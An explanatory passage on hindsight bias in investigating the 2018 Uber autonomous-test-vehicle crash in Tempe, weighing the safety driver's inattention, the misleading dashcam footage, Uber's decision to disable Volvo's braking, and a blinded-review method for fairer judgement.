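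A fair judgement of Vasquez's conduct should depend on how often and how long she looked away over the whole trip. Her last look down lasted about 5 seconds and seems reckless because Herzberg was crossing the road. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. That look was riskier, but nothing happened, so nobody would have investigated it. Over the whole trip, her conduct was poor whether or not anyone had been crossing.

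Hindsight can also make a hazard seem easier to spot. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing in for Herzberg, and saw the colleague when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The NTSB's allowance for where drivers look on a bend helps correct for this. The dashboard video, by contrast, makes Herzberg seem harder to spot than she was. She appears in it only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

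Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". This is easier to say after the crash, and Uber's engineers had a legitimate technical reason to switch off Volvo's braking. Uber later solved the problem by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's commands would take priority, which shows that a solution was possible but not that its importance was obvious in 2017. The 18 drivers caught using phones are better evidence against the company, because its managers knew about them before anyone died.

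An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by relying on evidence that was available before the accident. For example, they can mix recordings of the accident trip with recordings of other drivers' ordinary trips, end each one before the outcome is apparent, and ask reviewers who do not know which is which to judge the driver's attention. If only one driver seems inattentive, the main problem may be that driver. But if a third of Uber's 254 safety drivers in Tempe had been watching their phones, dismissing one would have left 84 others doing the same.
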